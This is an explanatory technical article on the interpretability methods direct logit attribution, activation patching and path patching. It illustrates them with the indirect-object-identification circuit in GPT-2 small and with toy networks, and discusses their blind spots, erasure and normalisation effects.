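# What logit attribution, activation patching and path patching cannot detect in language models

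## The three methods and the circuit they are most often tested on

Logit attribution, activation patching and path patching are methods for finding out which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain neural networks by working out what their internal parts compute. A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. When it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", a researcher can use these methods to investigate which parts supplied the answer. Logit attribution calculates what each part adds to the final prediction, without changing the model. Activation patching replaces one part's output with the output that part produced on a different text, and measures how the prediction changes. Path patching makes the same kind of replacement but lets it affect only chosen connections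 inside the model.

All three lean heavily on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from this sum and adds to it. Without this additive structure, it would be hard to define what one part of the model contributes.

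Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. At the current position a head computes a query vector, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector. The dot products of the query with the keys, after a softmax (a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights summing to one), give the head's attention pattern. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using the attention weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. If xⱼ is the normalised residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the attention from position i to position j, the head's output at position i is

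h(x)ᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where W_V produces the values and W_O is the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this separates into two operations. The queries and keys fix where the head reads from, while W_V and W_O together (the "OV matrix") fix what it moves and in what form it writes it down.

The other kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, a small network with one hidden layer of neurons. It processes each token's position separately, so it cannot move information between tokens.

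GPT-2 and similar models apply layer normalisation before each read from the residual stream and again before the final prediction. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread and applies a learned rescaling. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then converts the final vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the softmax exponentiates, the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For example, a logit difference of 3.56 makes the first token about 35 times as probable as the second.

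### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Researchers most often test these methods on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the right name, here "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) named the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* and looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that perform it. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads in each. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

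The later literature widely uses their shorthand for positions. IO is the indirect object (Mary). S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject (John), and S1+1 is the token right after S1, here "went". END is the last token, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

To remove the crucial information, Wang and colleagues also made "ABC" prompts, which keep the templates but use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name repeats, so nothing in the prompt identifies one name as the right answer.

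A model can solve IOI by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced something close to this procedure to 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Reads from → to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | S1+1 → S1 | Records at "went" that the token before it was "John" |
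| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 → S1 | Signals that "John" has appeared before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 → S1+1 | Gives the same signal by a different route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END → S2 | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END → IO | Copies "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END → names | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
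| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END → names, with variations | Mostly copies names, chiefly in the absence of the name movers |

On the example sentence, the circuit works roughly as follows. At "went", a previous token head records that the preceding token was "John". At the second "John", an induction head attends to "went" because the token before it matches the current one, while the duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John". Three of the induction and duplicate token heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) have such diffuse attention patterns that the study calls them "fuzzy". The S-inhibition heads carry the result to END and write it into the queries of the name movers, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary".

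The S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the identity of the name. Wang and colleagues separated them by swapping in S-inhibition outputs from sentences that altered only one of the two. The resulting logit difference was approximately 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal. Each signal counts as +1 if intact and −1 if inverted, and the name signal counts as 0 if it concerns an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than the name, which one would not guess from the simple recipe.

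The evidence that name movers copy names is fairly direct. On IOI sentences, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. To see what each head would output if it attended only to one name, the team also took the residual stream at that name, early in the model, and multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and the unembedding. For the three name movers, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers do the reverse, and the team could only speculate that this may lower the loss when the model guesses wrong. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent compensation like that of the backup heads reflects a fixed response already at work in the intact model.

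With only these 26 heads active and the outputs of all other heads replaced by their averages over ABC prompts, the logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. The circuit includes only attention heads. The MLP layers stayed in place throughout, and their role in the task remained largely unexamined.

Researchers still use the IOI task, although GPT-2 small has long since stopped being interesting in itself. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls IOI one of the most studied tasks in mechanistic interpretability, and it is one of four tasks in MIB, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) released a software library with thirteen circuit-finding algorithms, seven of which were still validated only on IOI in GPT-2. Having a published circuit makes IOI useful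 for comparing methods, but it is a slightly awkward standard because that circuit was itself found using path patching, activation patching and projections onto the logits.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, or DLA, uses the additive structure of the residual stream directly. The final residual stream at END is a sum:

x_final = embedding + Σ (outputs of all heads) + Σ (outputs of all MLP layers)

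Let d be the unembedding vector of "Mary" minus that of "John". Without layer normalisation, the logit difference would be the dot product d · x_final. Because x_final is a sum, this would split into one dot product per term, giving each component its own share of the logit difference.

The final layer normalisation complicates this, because it divides by a number that depends on all the components at once. The standard fix has two steps. As *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) explains, the linear parts of the operation (subtracting the mean and applying the learned rescaling) can go into the neighbouring weight matrices. That leaves a division by a single scale factor S, proportional to the size of the residual stream. The analyst then takes the value S had on the actual run and treats it as a constant. With d adjusted for the linear parts, the attribution of a component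 with output c is

DLA(c) = (d · c) / S

The contributions of all components, plus a constant from the model's bias terms, add up exactly to the logit difference the model produced. Freezing S makes it possible to split the result into these parts. It does not change the result itself, as *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes.

For example, suppose S is 4 and the bias terms cancel. One head's output has a dot product of 12 with d, another head's has −4, and everything else together has 6. Dividing by S gives attributions of 3, −1 and 1.5, which add up to a logit difference of 3.5. The first head increases the logit difference in favour of "Mary", and the second reduces it.

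The division can go further than whole heads. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so its attribution splits into one term per source position:

Aᵢⱼ (d · W_O W_V xⱼ) / S, with i the END position

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) makes use of this for single tokens' logits, adding up the terms over whole stretches of the prompt to get the contribution of two different sources of text to the next token. (It leaves layer normalisation out of its formula altogether.)

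DLA computes the attribution of every component from one ordinary run of the model, with no second prompt and no intervention. It measures only what a component adds to the final sum. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes this as skipping the computation of the components downstream.

Direct logit attribution (DLA) grew out of the "logit lens", a 2020 technique that applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) presents DLA as the same idea applied to single components. Elhage and colleagues provided the mathematical basis by multiplying out the layers of small transformers without MLP layers, which turned each model into a sum with one term for each route from input to output. In May 2022, *Scaling Laws and Interpretability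 of Learning from Repeated Data* attributed logits to heads in two-layer models of this kind to see how repeated training data had disrupted their induction heads, but found per-token losses easier to interpret. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues used an unscaled version of DLA, taking the dot product of a head's output with a name's unembedding vector. They left out the final normalisation because approximating it was complicated and gave similar plots.

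### Activation patching and ablation

Unlike DLA, activation patching intervenes on the model. It requires a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which lacks or changes the relevant information. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt ("The Eiffel Tower is in") and the researcher stores the outputs of its components.
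2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and the researcher records its answer.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the stored clean output of one component overwrites that component's output.

If the model outputs "Paris" in the patched run, the component presumably carried information that matters for that answer. The patch doesn't affect anything upstream of the patched site. Later components run as normal on the altered residual stream, so the result includes their responses to the change. The researcher repeats the patched run for every component of interest, which means 144 runs to cover all the attention heads in GPT-2 small. A site can also be larger or smaller than a head, from the whole residual stream at one layer and position down to a single neuron.

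The usual score is the share of the logit difference that the patch restores. Writing LD for the logit difference between the clean prompt's answer and a chosen wrong answer,

restored share = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. With a clean value of 3.5, a corrupted value of 0 and a patched value of 0.7, the score is 0.2. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) applies the same formula to transformers trained on elliptic curves, with a curve of rank 0 as the clean input and one of rank 1 as the corrupted input, and averages over 200 pairs.

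The three runs above describe denoising, which puts a clean activation into the corrupted run. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run, and the natural score is then the share of the logit difference lost. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn against treating the two as mirror images. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. They differ partly because an activation stored from the clean run already incorporates the clean computation upstream of it. Restoring a late component can therefore restore the behaviour even when several necessary earlier components are still corrupted.

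Noising is closely related to ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and see what stops working. The kinds of ablation differ in what replaces that contribution.

| Intervention | Value put in | Run | Researcher looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | The component's output on the clean prompt | Corrupted | Restored behaviour |
| Noising, or resample ablation | The component's output on another prompt | Clean | Broken behaviour |
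| Mean ablation | The component's average output over a set of prompts | Clean | Broken behaviour |
| Zero ablation | Zeros | Clean | Broken behaviour |

Suppose a head raises the logit difference by 5 on the clean prompt, by 3 on average over a reference set, and by 1 on a corrupted prompt. Zero ablation then lowers the logit difference by 5, mean ablation by 2, and resampling from the corrupted prompt by 4, not counting any resulting changes in later components. A reported ablation effect is therefore incomplete unless the replacement for the head's output is specified.

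Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation. They considered zero arbitrary, since later components might rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over ABC prompts rather than IOI sentences because every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over them would still carry the information that some name repeats, which is part of what the ablation has to remove. They averaged only across sentences from the same template because a given position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

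The way the prompt is corrupted affects which components stand out. Besides using ABC names, a common option for IOI is to replace S2 with the other name, which flips the right answer from "Mary" to "John". Another is to leave the text unchanged and add random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens.

Activation patching has many other names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. Zhang and Nanda cite two early applications to language models. In 2020, Jesse Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to investigate gender bias, and in 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noisy embeddings to look for where GPT models recall facts.

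### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to every later component that reads its output. Researchers often want to know something narrower, such as whether head 7.3 affects the answer by changing where the name movers attend. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to answer such questions. It uses an original prompt (an IOI sentence), a new prompt (its ABC counterpart), a sender head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream. It requires four passes through the model.

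1. Run the model on the new prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and store all activations.
3. Run the model on the original prompt with the sender's output replaced by its output from the new prompt. Freeze every other head at its output from the original prompt. Recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisations, and save the value that each receiver would now take.
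4. Run the model on the original prompt once more, this time with the sender back to normal and the receivers set to their saved values. Recompute everything after the receivers, attention heads included, and compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched model.

The freezing in step 3 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through another attention head. Routes through MLP layers stay open because step 3 recomputes those layers. "Direct" in this study therefore means "through no other head", a looser sense than in DLA, where a direct contribution reaches the final sum through no other component. When the receiver is the final residual stream, step 4 consists only of the last normalisation and the unembedding.

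Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts at each stage. With the final residual stream as the receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 (the name movers) caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 (the negative name movers) caused a large rise. With the name movers' queries as receivers, they found the four S-inhibition heads. Tracing the value inputs of those four heads led to two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, and tracing their key inputs led to the three fuzzy heads. The induction heads' key inputs led to the previous token heads.

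A year later Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of routes through a network. Their trick is to copy parts of the computation until each route has an input of its own. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to a running sum. Its output is

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

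The input x occurs four times, once for each route from input to output. Numbering the occurrences gives

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

and a researcher can now change the input to one route and leave the others alone. Say that f₀ doubles its input, f₁ triples its input, the original input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. The unpatched output is 3 × (2 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0, which patches the route through f₀ and then f₁, gives 3 × (0 + 1) + 2 + 1 = 6. Ordinary activation patching of f₀ changes x₃ and x₁ together, and gives 3 × (0 + 1) + 0 + 1 = 4.

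Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use path patching mainly to test explanations, each of which lists the routes that supposedly matter. They give all the other routes the counterfactual input, and if the explanation is right, the output should hardly change. They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. On their scale, 0% is as bad as assuming that the induction heads do nothing, and 100% means the loss is unchanged on every example. Their first explanation, in which the induction heads read the tokens directly and match them with the help of one previous token head, scored 28.2%. The score rose to 48.6% when they added routes that pass through first-layer heads without leaving the token's own position and restricted the previous token head to the single token before the match.

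## Direct, total and path-specific effects

All three methods score each component, and their scores often differ. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) scored every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model by logit attribution and by ablation, and found little correlation between the scores except in the late layers. Such differing scores can both be correct, because the two methods measure different causal quantities.

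The distinction between direct and total effects comes from causal inference in statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) illustrates it with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy promotes clots. The pill's direct effect is its effect on clotting with pregnancy held constant, while its total effect also includes the change in clotting that comes from preventing pregnancies. The two effects can have opposite signs. A biologist would probably want the direct effect, because it does not depend on how likely a woman is to become pregnant, but someone predicting how many women will develop clots needs the total effect.

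### Definitions

Take a component whose output on the clean prompt is c, and let c′ be the output that replaces it. Let M stand for the outputs of all later components. These depend on the first component, so M(c) is what they produce in the clean run and M(c′) is what they produce after the replacement. With LD for the logit difference,

total effect = LD(c, M(c)) − LD(c′, M(c′))

direct effect = LD(c, M(c)) − LD(c′, M(c))

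In the first formula, the later components respond to the change, while in the second they stay at their clean outputs. A positive effect means the component supports the right answer, though McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their sign is reversed. The indirect effect keeps the component's own output at c and changes only the later components' outputs, from M(c) to M(c′).

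Noising a component measures its total effect, by construction. The link between DLA and the direct effect takes a line of algebra, which McGrath and colleagues work through. With the normalisation scale S frozen, holding the later components constant makes their terms in the sum cancel, which leaves

direct effect = (d · c) / S − (d · c′) / S

The first term is the component's DLA. The second is the replacement's contribution towards the answer, which is zero in a zero ablation and usually negligible if the replacement comes from a well-chosen other prompt. For the head with a DLA of 3 in the earlier example, where S was 4, a replacement with d · c′ = 2 gives a direct effect of 3 − 2/4 = 2.5.

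A path-specific effect counts only the influence that travels along chosen routes. In Pearl's definition, each variable's inputs take their new values if they arrive along a chosen route and keep their original values otherwise. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this modified system. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a deterministic version of this definition. Choosing only the direct connection to the output gives the direct effect, and choosing every route gives the total effect.

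Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear systems, but not in general. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only in combination with aspirin. Suppose also that aspirin alone does nothing. The total effect of treatment is then recovery. The direct effect is zero, because holding aspirin at its untreated level means the patient gets the treatment without aspirin. The indirect effect is also zero, because the patient gets aspirin without the treatment. To get effects that add up to the total, one has to measure the second with the first change still in place. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) splits a total effect this way, into the effect along some paths and the effect along the rest. The size of each part can depend on which set of paths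 comes first, so path scores measured separately need not sum to anything meaningful.

Holding the intermediate variables constant also requires values to hold them at. Pearl calls a direct effect *natural* if these variables keep the values they would have had without the intervention, and *controlled* if the experimenter picks the values. In the aspirin example, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect is nonzero if everyone gets aspirin. The frozen heads in Wang and colleagues' path patching correspond to the natural version.

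Papers use different names for the same measurement. McGrath and colleagues treat the component as the cause, so noising it measures the component's total effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the prompt as the cause and the component as something the prompt acts through, so they call the same measurement a "natural indirect effect". *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and notes that Pearl and later statisticians use that name for different quantities. Below, "total effect" means the total effect of a component.

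### A network small enough to work by hand

Consider a network with five components, given an IOI prompt.

- W writes +2 to the logit difference.
- E reads W's output and writes the opposite, −2.
- D writes nothing to the logit difference, but it switches on N.
- N writes +3 when D has switched it on.
- B writes 0 while N is active and +2 when N is silent.

The clean logit difference is 2 − 2 + 0 + 3 + 0 = 3. The corrupted prompt has no right name, so all five components write 0. That includes B, which has nothing to copy even though N writes 0. The example leaves out layer normalisation.

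| Component | DLA, or noising only the direct path to the output | Noising the component |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0 |
| E | −2 | −2 |
| D | 0 | 1 |
| N | 3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| N and B together | 3 | 3 |

Each noising entry is a drop in the logit difference, so −2 means a rise from 3 to 5. The five single-component entries in the DLA column add up to the logit difference, 3. Those in the noising column add up to 0, even though corrupting everything at once lowers the logit difference by 3, so total effects are not shares of the output.

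W has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0. Noising W removes its +2, but E then has nothing to cancel and writes 0, so the logit difference stays at 3. The output depends on E, and E depends on W, yet the output doesn't depend on W. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains this pattern with an example from the philosophy of causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Ducking saved the hiker's life and the boulder caused the ducking, but the hiker would also have lived without the boulder. Real models contain components that erase the output of earlier ones, much as E does.

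The direct path's score of 2 depends on freezing everything after W. The original path patching procedure of Wang and colleagues recomputes MLP layers, so if E were one, the "direct" path from W to the output would score 0.

E's direct and total effects are both −2 because no other component reads E. You can't tell from either number that E is only cancelling W.

D scores 0 under DLA because it writes nothing towards either name. Noising D turns N off, which removes 3, but B then contributes 2, so D's total effect is 1. Path-specific effects separate these two parts, with 3 for the route from D through N straight to the output and −2 for the route from D through N and then B. The result depends on how the experiment treats B, though. With D as the sender and N as the receiver, Wang and colleagues' procedure would give 1, because the final pass lets everything after the receiver respond.

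Denoising D would give a total effect of 3, because B already writes nothing in the corrupted run and so has no contribution to lose when N becomes active. A component's total effect therefore depends on the run in which it is measured.

N supplies the entire clean logit difference of 3, but removing N reduces the difference by only 1. If B wrote +3 when N wrote nothing, noising would show an effect of 0 for both N and D.

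B writes 0 on both the clean and the corrupted prompt, so noising it changes nothing. Mueller compares such cases to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it first, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had not. Billy's throw shows up as a possible cause only when Suzy's is removed.

Similarly, one has to remove N to find B. Noising both has an effect of 3, although their separate effects add up to only 1. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the remaining 2 a cross-interaction, a part of the joint effect that appears in no single-component measurement. They found a milder case in GPT-2 small, where the noising effect of backup head 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers are ablated.

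Both columns of the table are correct. N contributes 3 to the intact network, and the network does 1 worse without it.

### Blind spots, noise and misreadings

A blind spot is a difference between two possible mechanisms that doesn't change any of a given method's readings. The term therefore applies to a method and a pair of mechanisms, not to a single component. Testing more prompts can't reveal the difference, because both mechanisms would produce the same readings on every prompt. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) gives a formal account of such indistinguishable mechanisms.

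Using too few prompts is one of three other failures that can look similar in practice. Researchers can compute the effect for a single pair of prompts exactly by running the model, so it has no sampling error. But they usually want the average effect over a whole class of prompts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) points out that a finite sample only estimates that average. The exact effects it reports for the connections in GPT-2 small on IOI varied a lot from prompt to prompt.

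Better estimation can reduce this problem. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and used each set to look for a circuit. With their new method for scoring connections, the four circuits overlapped at least as much as with the previous leading method, and often more.

Wu and colleagues also found variation that a larger sample would not remove. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups, and the circuits for one group share almost no connections with those for the other. More prompts from the same mixture would only give a more precise average of two different circuits. Patching can still detect the difference if the researcher examines each template separately.

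A threshold that is too high can also make researchers miss components. They usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some cut-off, which Mueller calls arbitrary because it turns graded effects into a yes-or-no circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, used a 2% threshold to pick their backup heads and said the choice was arbitrary. Some metrics, such as accuracy, have a threshold built in, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using accuracy to search for components. In the toy network, noising D lowers the logit difference from 3 to 2, but accuracy doesn't change because "Mary" is still the top answer.

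The last failure is drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. Noising N lowers the logit difference by 1, which is the effect of removing N. N supplies the entire logit difference of 3, so inferring from the drop of 1 that N supplies only a third would be a mistake. McGrath and colleagues warn against a common version of this mistake, which is to treat a component as unimportant because ablating it has little effect.

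Two entries in the noising column show how to tell these failures apart. Take the 0 for W first, and compare the toy network with a second one in which

- W writes nothing,
- E writes −2 without reading W,
- D switches on N, as before,
- N writes +5, and
- B writes +4 when N is silent.

The clean logit difference is again −2 + 5 = 3, and on the corrupted prompt all components again write 0. Noising the components one at a time gives W 0, E −2, D 1, N 1 and B 0, as in the first network. W supports the right answer in the first network and is idle in the second, but single-component noising has a blind spot here and cannot distinguish the two, even with more prompts or a lower threshold. Concluding from the 0 that W is idle would be a further mistake, because the 0 only means that removing W alone leaves the logit difference unchanged. DLA distinguishes the networks, giving W 2 in the first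 and 0 in the second. Noising N and B together also distinguishes them, since it lowers the logit difference by 3 in the first network and 5 in the second.

Suppose the effect of noising D averages 1 but varies between prompt pairs with a standard deviation of 2. With four pairs, the standard error is 2/√4 = 1, as large as the effect, so a researcher could easily conclude that D does nothing. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 0.1 and the effect is obvious. A threshold of 1.5 would still exclude D, but a threshold of 0.5 would include it. More pairs and a lower threshold can fix these failures because the effect of noising D depends on whether D switches N on. If N switched itself on and D were disconnected, noising D would give 0 on every pair. DLA would give D a 0 in either case, however many prompts the researcher used.

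## Indirect effects and erased signals in logit attribution

The attributions that DLA computes always add up to the logit difference. Reading one of them as a measure of what that component does for the answer takes more, namely three premises about the model:

- what a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end,
- the component does its work by writing towards output tokens, and
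- the normalisation scale S would stay the same without the component.

All three fail in real models, and a different kind of mechanism goes missing each time.

### Components that work through other components

In the toy network, D switched on N but had an attribution of 0. Like D, 13 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit (the previous token, duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads) influence the answer mainly by changing what other heads do.

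For nine of the thirteen heads, the sum that DLA breaks down doesn't include the relevant output. A previous token head acts at "went" and an induction head at the second "John", but the sum at END includes only what each component wrote at END. An induction head still gets an attribution for its output at END, but that output has little to do with its role in the task. The S-inhibition heads do write at END, but their output mostly acts by changing the name movers' queries. A researcher using only DLA would find the name movers and might conclude that they select the name, when they actually copy a name whose selection depends on earlier heads.

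*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes a test for whether a component affects the output only indirectly, in two-layer transformers that sort lists. The test deletes the first attention layer's output from the residual stream right after the first MLP layer has read it. If the sorted output stays the same, the attention layer affects it only through the MLP layer, and any DLA score for the attention layer is irrelevant. A second test leaves the MLP layer's output in place for the second layer and subtracts it just before the final readout. At least five of the trained models did not pass, in two cases because the second attention layer also used other parts of the residual stream.

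### Erasure in a four-layer model

Erasure violates the assumption that a component's output stays in the residual stream. A transformer has many more neurons and attention-head dimensions than residual stream dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space by erasing what earlier ones wrote. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. Leftover values from one pass can disturb the next, so its theoretical constructions reset intermediate values to zero after use. This doesn't show that ordinary trained models do the same.

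In the toy network, DLA attributed 2 to W and −2 to its eraser E. If E instead wrote −2 on every IOI prompt without reading W, all attributions would stay the same, so DLA can't distinguish the two networks. Noising W can, because the logit difference stays at 3 if E is an eraser and falls to 1 if E writes −2 regardless of W.

Janiak and colleagues looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a transformer in the style of GPT-2 with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and 512 residual stream dimensions. They measured how much of a component's output b is present in another vector a with the *projection ratio*,

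PR(a, b) = (a · b) / ‖b‖²

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. If a is the residual stream, a ratio of 1 means that b is there in full, and 0 means that nothing is left along its direction. If a is the output of a later component, a negative ratio means that this component writes against b, and −1 means that it cancels b along that direction.

Across 300 random samples of the training data, head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2) stood out. The median projection ratio went to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed close to 1 through layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output. Their summed output had a median projection ratio of −0.907, which the paper reports as 90.7% erased. The middle half of the values lay between −1.128 and −0.700, so in at least a quarter of cases the six heads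 more than cancelled L0H2's output.

The six heads might write in that direction regardless of L0H2's output. To test this, the team subtracted L0H2's output from the six heads' value inputs and left the rest of the residual stream alone. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. The team estimated that around 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on the six heads reading L0H2's output. The ratio still fell after layer 2 in the patched run, so later components seem to erase some of the signal too.

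To measure how much this distorts DLA, the team took the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 samples. They attributed the logit difference between the two predictions to L0H2 and, separately, to the part of the six heads' output that came from reading L0H2. The two attributions had a correlation of −0.702, and the best-fitting line had a slope of −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. This figure need not match the 90.7%, because it excludes erasure that doesn't depend on L0H2 and counts only effects on the logit difference between two tokens.

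Finally, the team picked four tokens whose unembedding vectors align with L0H2's output and, for each token, wrote a prompt that makes it the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| "class MyClass:" and, on the next line, "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
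| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

DLA gave L0H2 a substantial contribution on all four prompts. That attribution hardly changed when 300 random texts replaced the head's input, though unrelated text should have removed it if the head had been using the cupboard sentence to predict "bottom". The same test drastically changed the attributions of four other heads, which had the highest attributions on the four prompts.

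Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions and that its high attributions are an artefact of erasure. The prompts show instead that L0H2 writes nearly the same amount towards these tokens whatever its input. A head that raised the logit of "bottom" by a constant amount would behave the same way even if no later head erased its output. The naive reading of L0H2's attribution is therefore wrong both because later heads remove much of the output and because the output carries little information about the prompt.

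A constant contribution is easy to correct for without patching. The direct effect already subtracts the replacement output's attribution, and the difference would be close to zero for L0H2 on these prompts. Janiak and colleagues similarly recommend averaging over prompts with different right answers so that spurious contributions cancel out. Genuine erasure is harder to correct for, because the subtraction doesn't show whether another component removes what the head wrote.

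The evidence for erasure itself is strong, but it concerns one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues included a notebook for checking other models when they first posted the work in August 2023. The experiments also don't identify which components use L0H2's output before layer 2 removes it, although the team's definition of erasure includes such use.

### Effects through the normalisation

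Freezing S can hide a component's effect completely. In the earlier example, the dot products were 12, −4 and 6, S was 4, and the logit difference was 3.5. If an added neuron writes a long vector at right angles to d, raising S from 4 to 5, its attribution is 0, but the logit difference falls to 14/5 = 2.8.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how neurons of this kind, called "entropy neurons", work in the last MLP layer. They have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any token's logit directly. In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix turns 768 dimensions into 50,257 logits, and about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on any of them. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, which raises S and shrinks all the logits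 together.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set single neurons to their average activation and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with S free to change and once with S frozen. Freezing S made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a large difference for six entropy neurons, and for some of those only a small fraction of the effect remained. Entropy neurons scale all logits together, so they change the model's confidence but rarely its top prediction. When a text repeats itself, for example, they lower the model's confidence that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't. The team found entropy neurons in several model families, in models as large as the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

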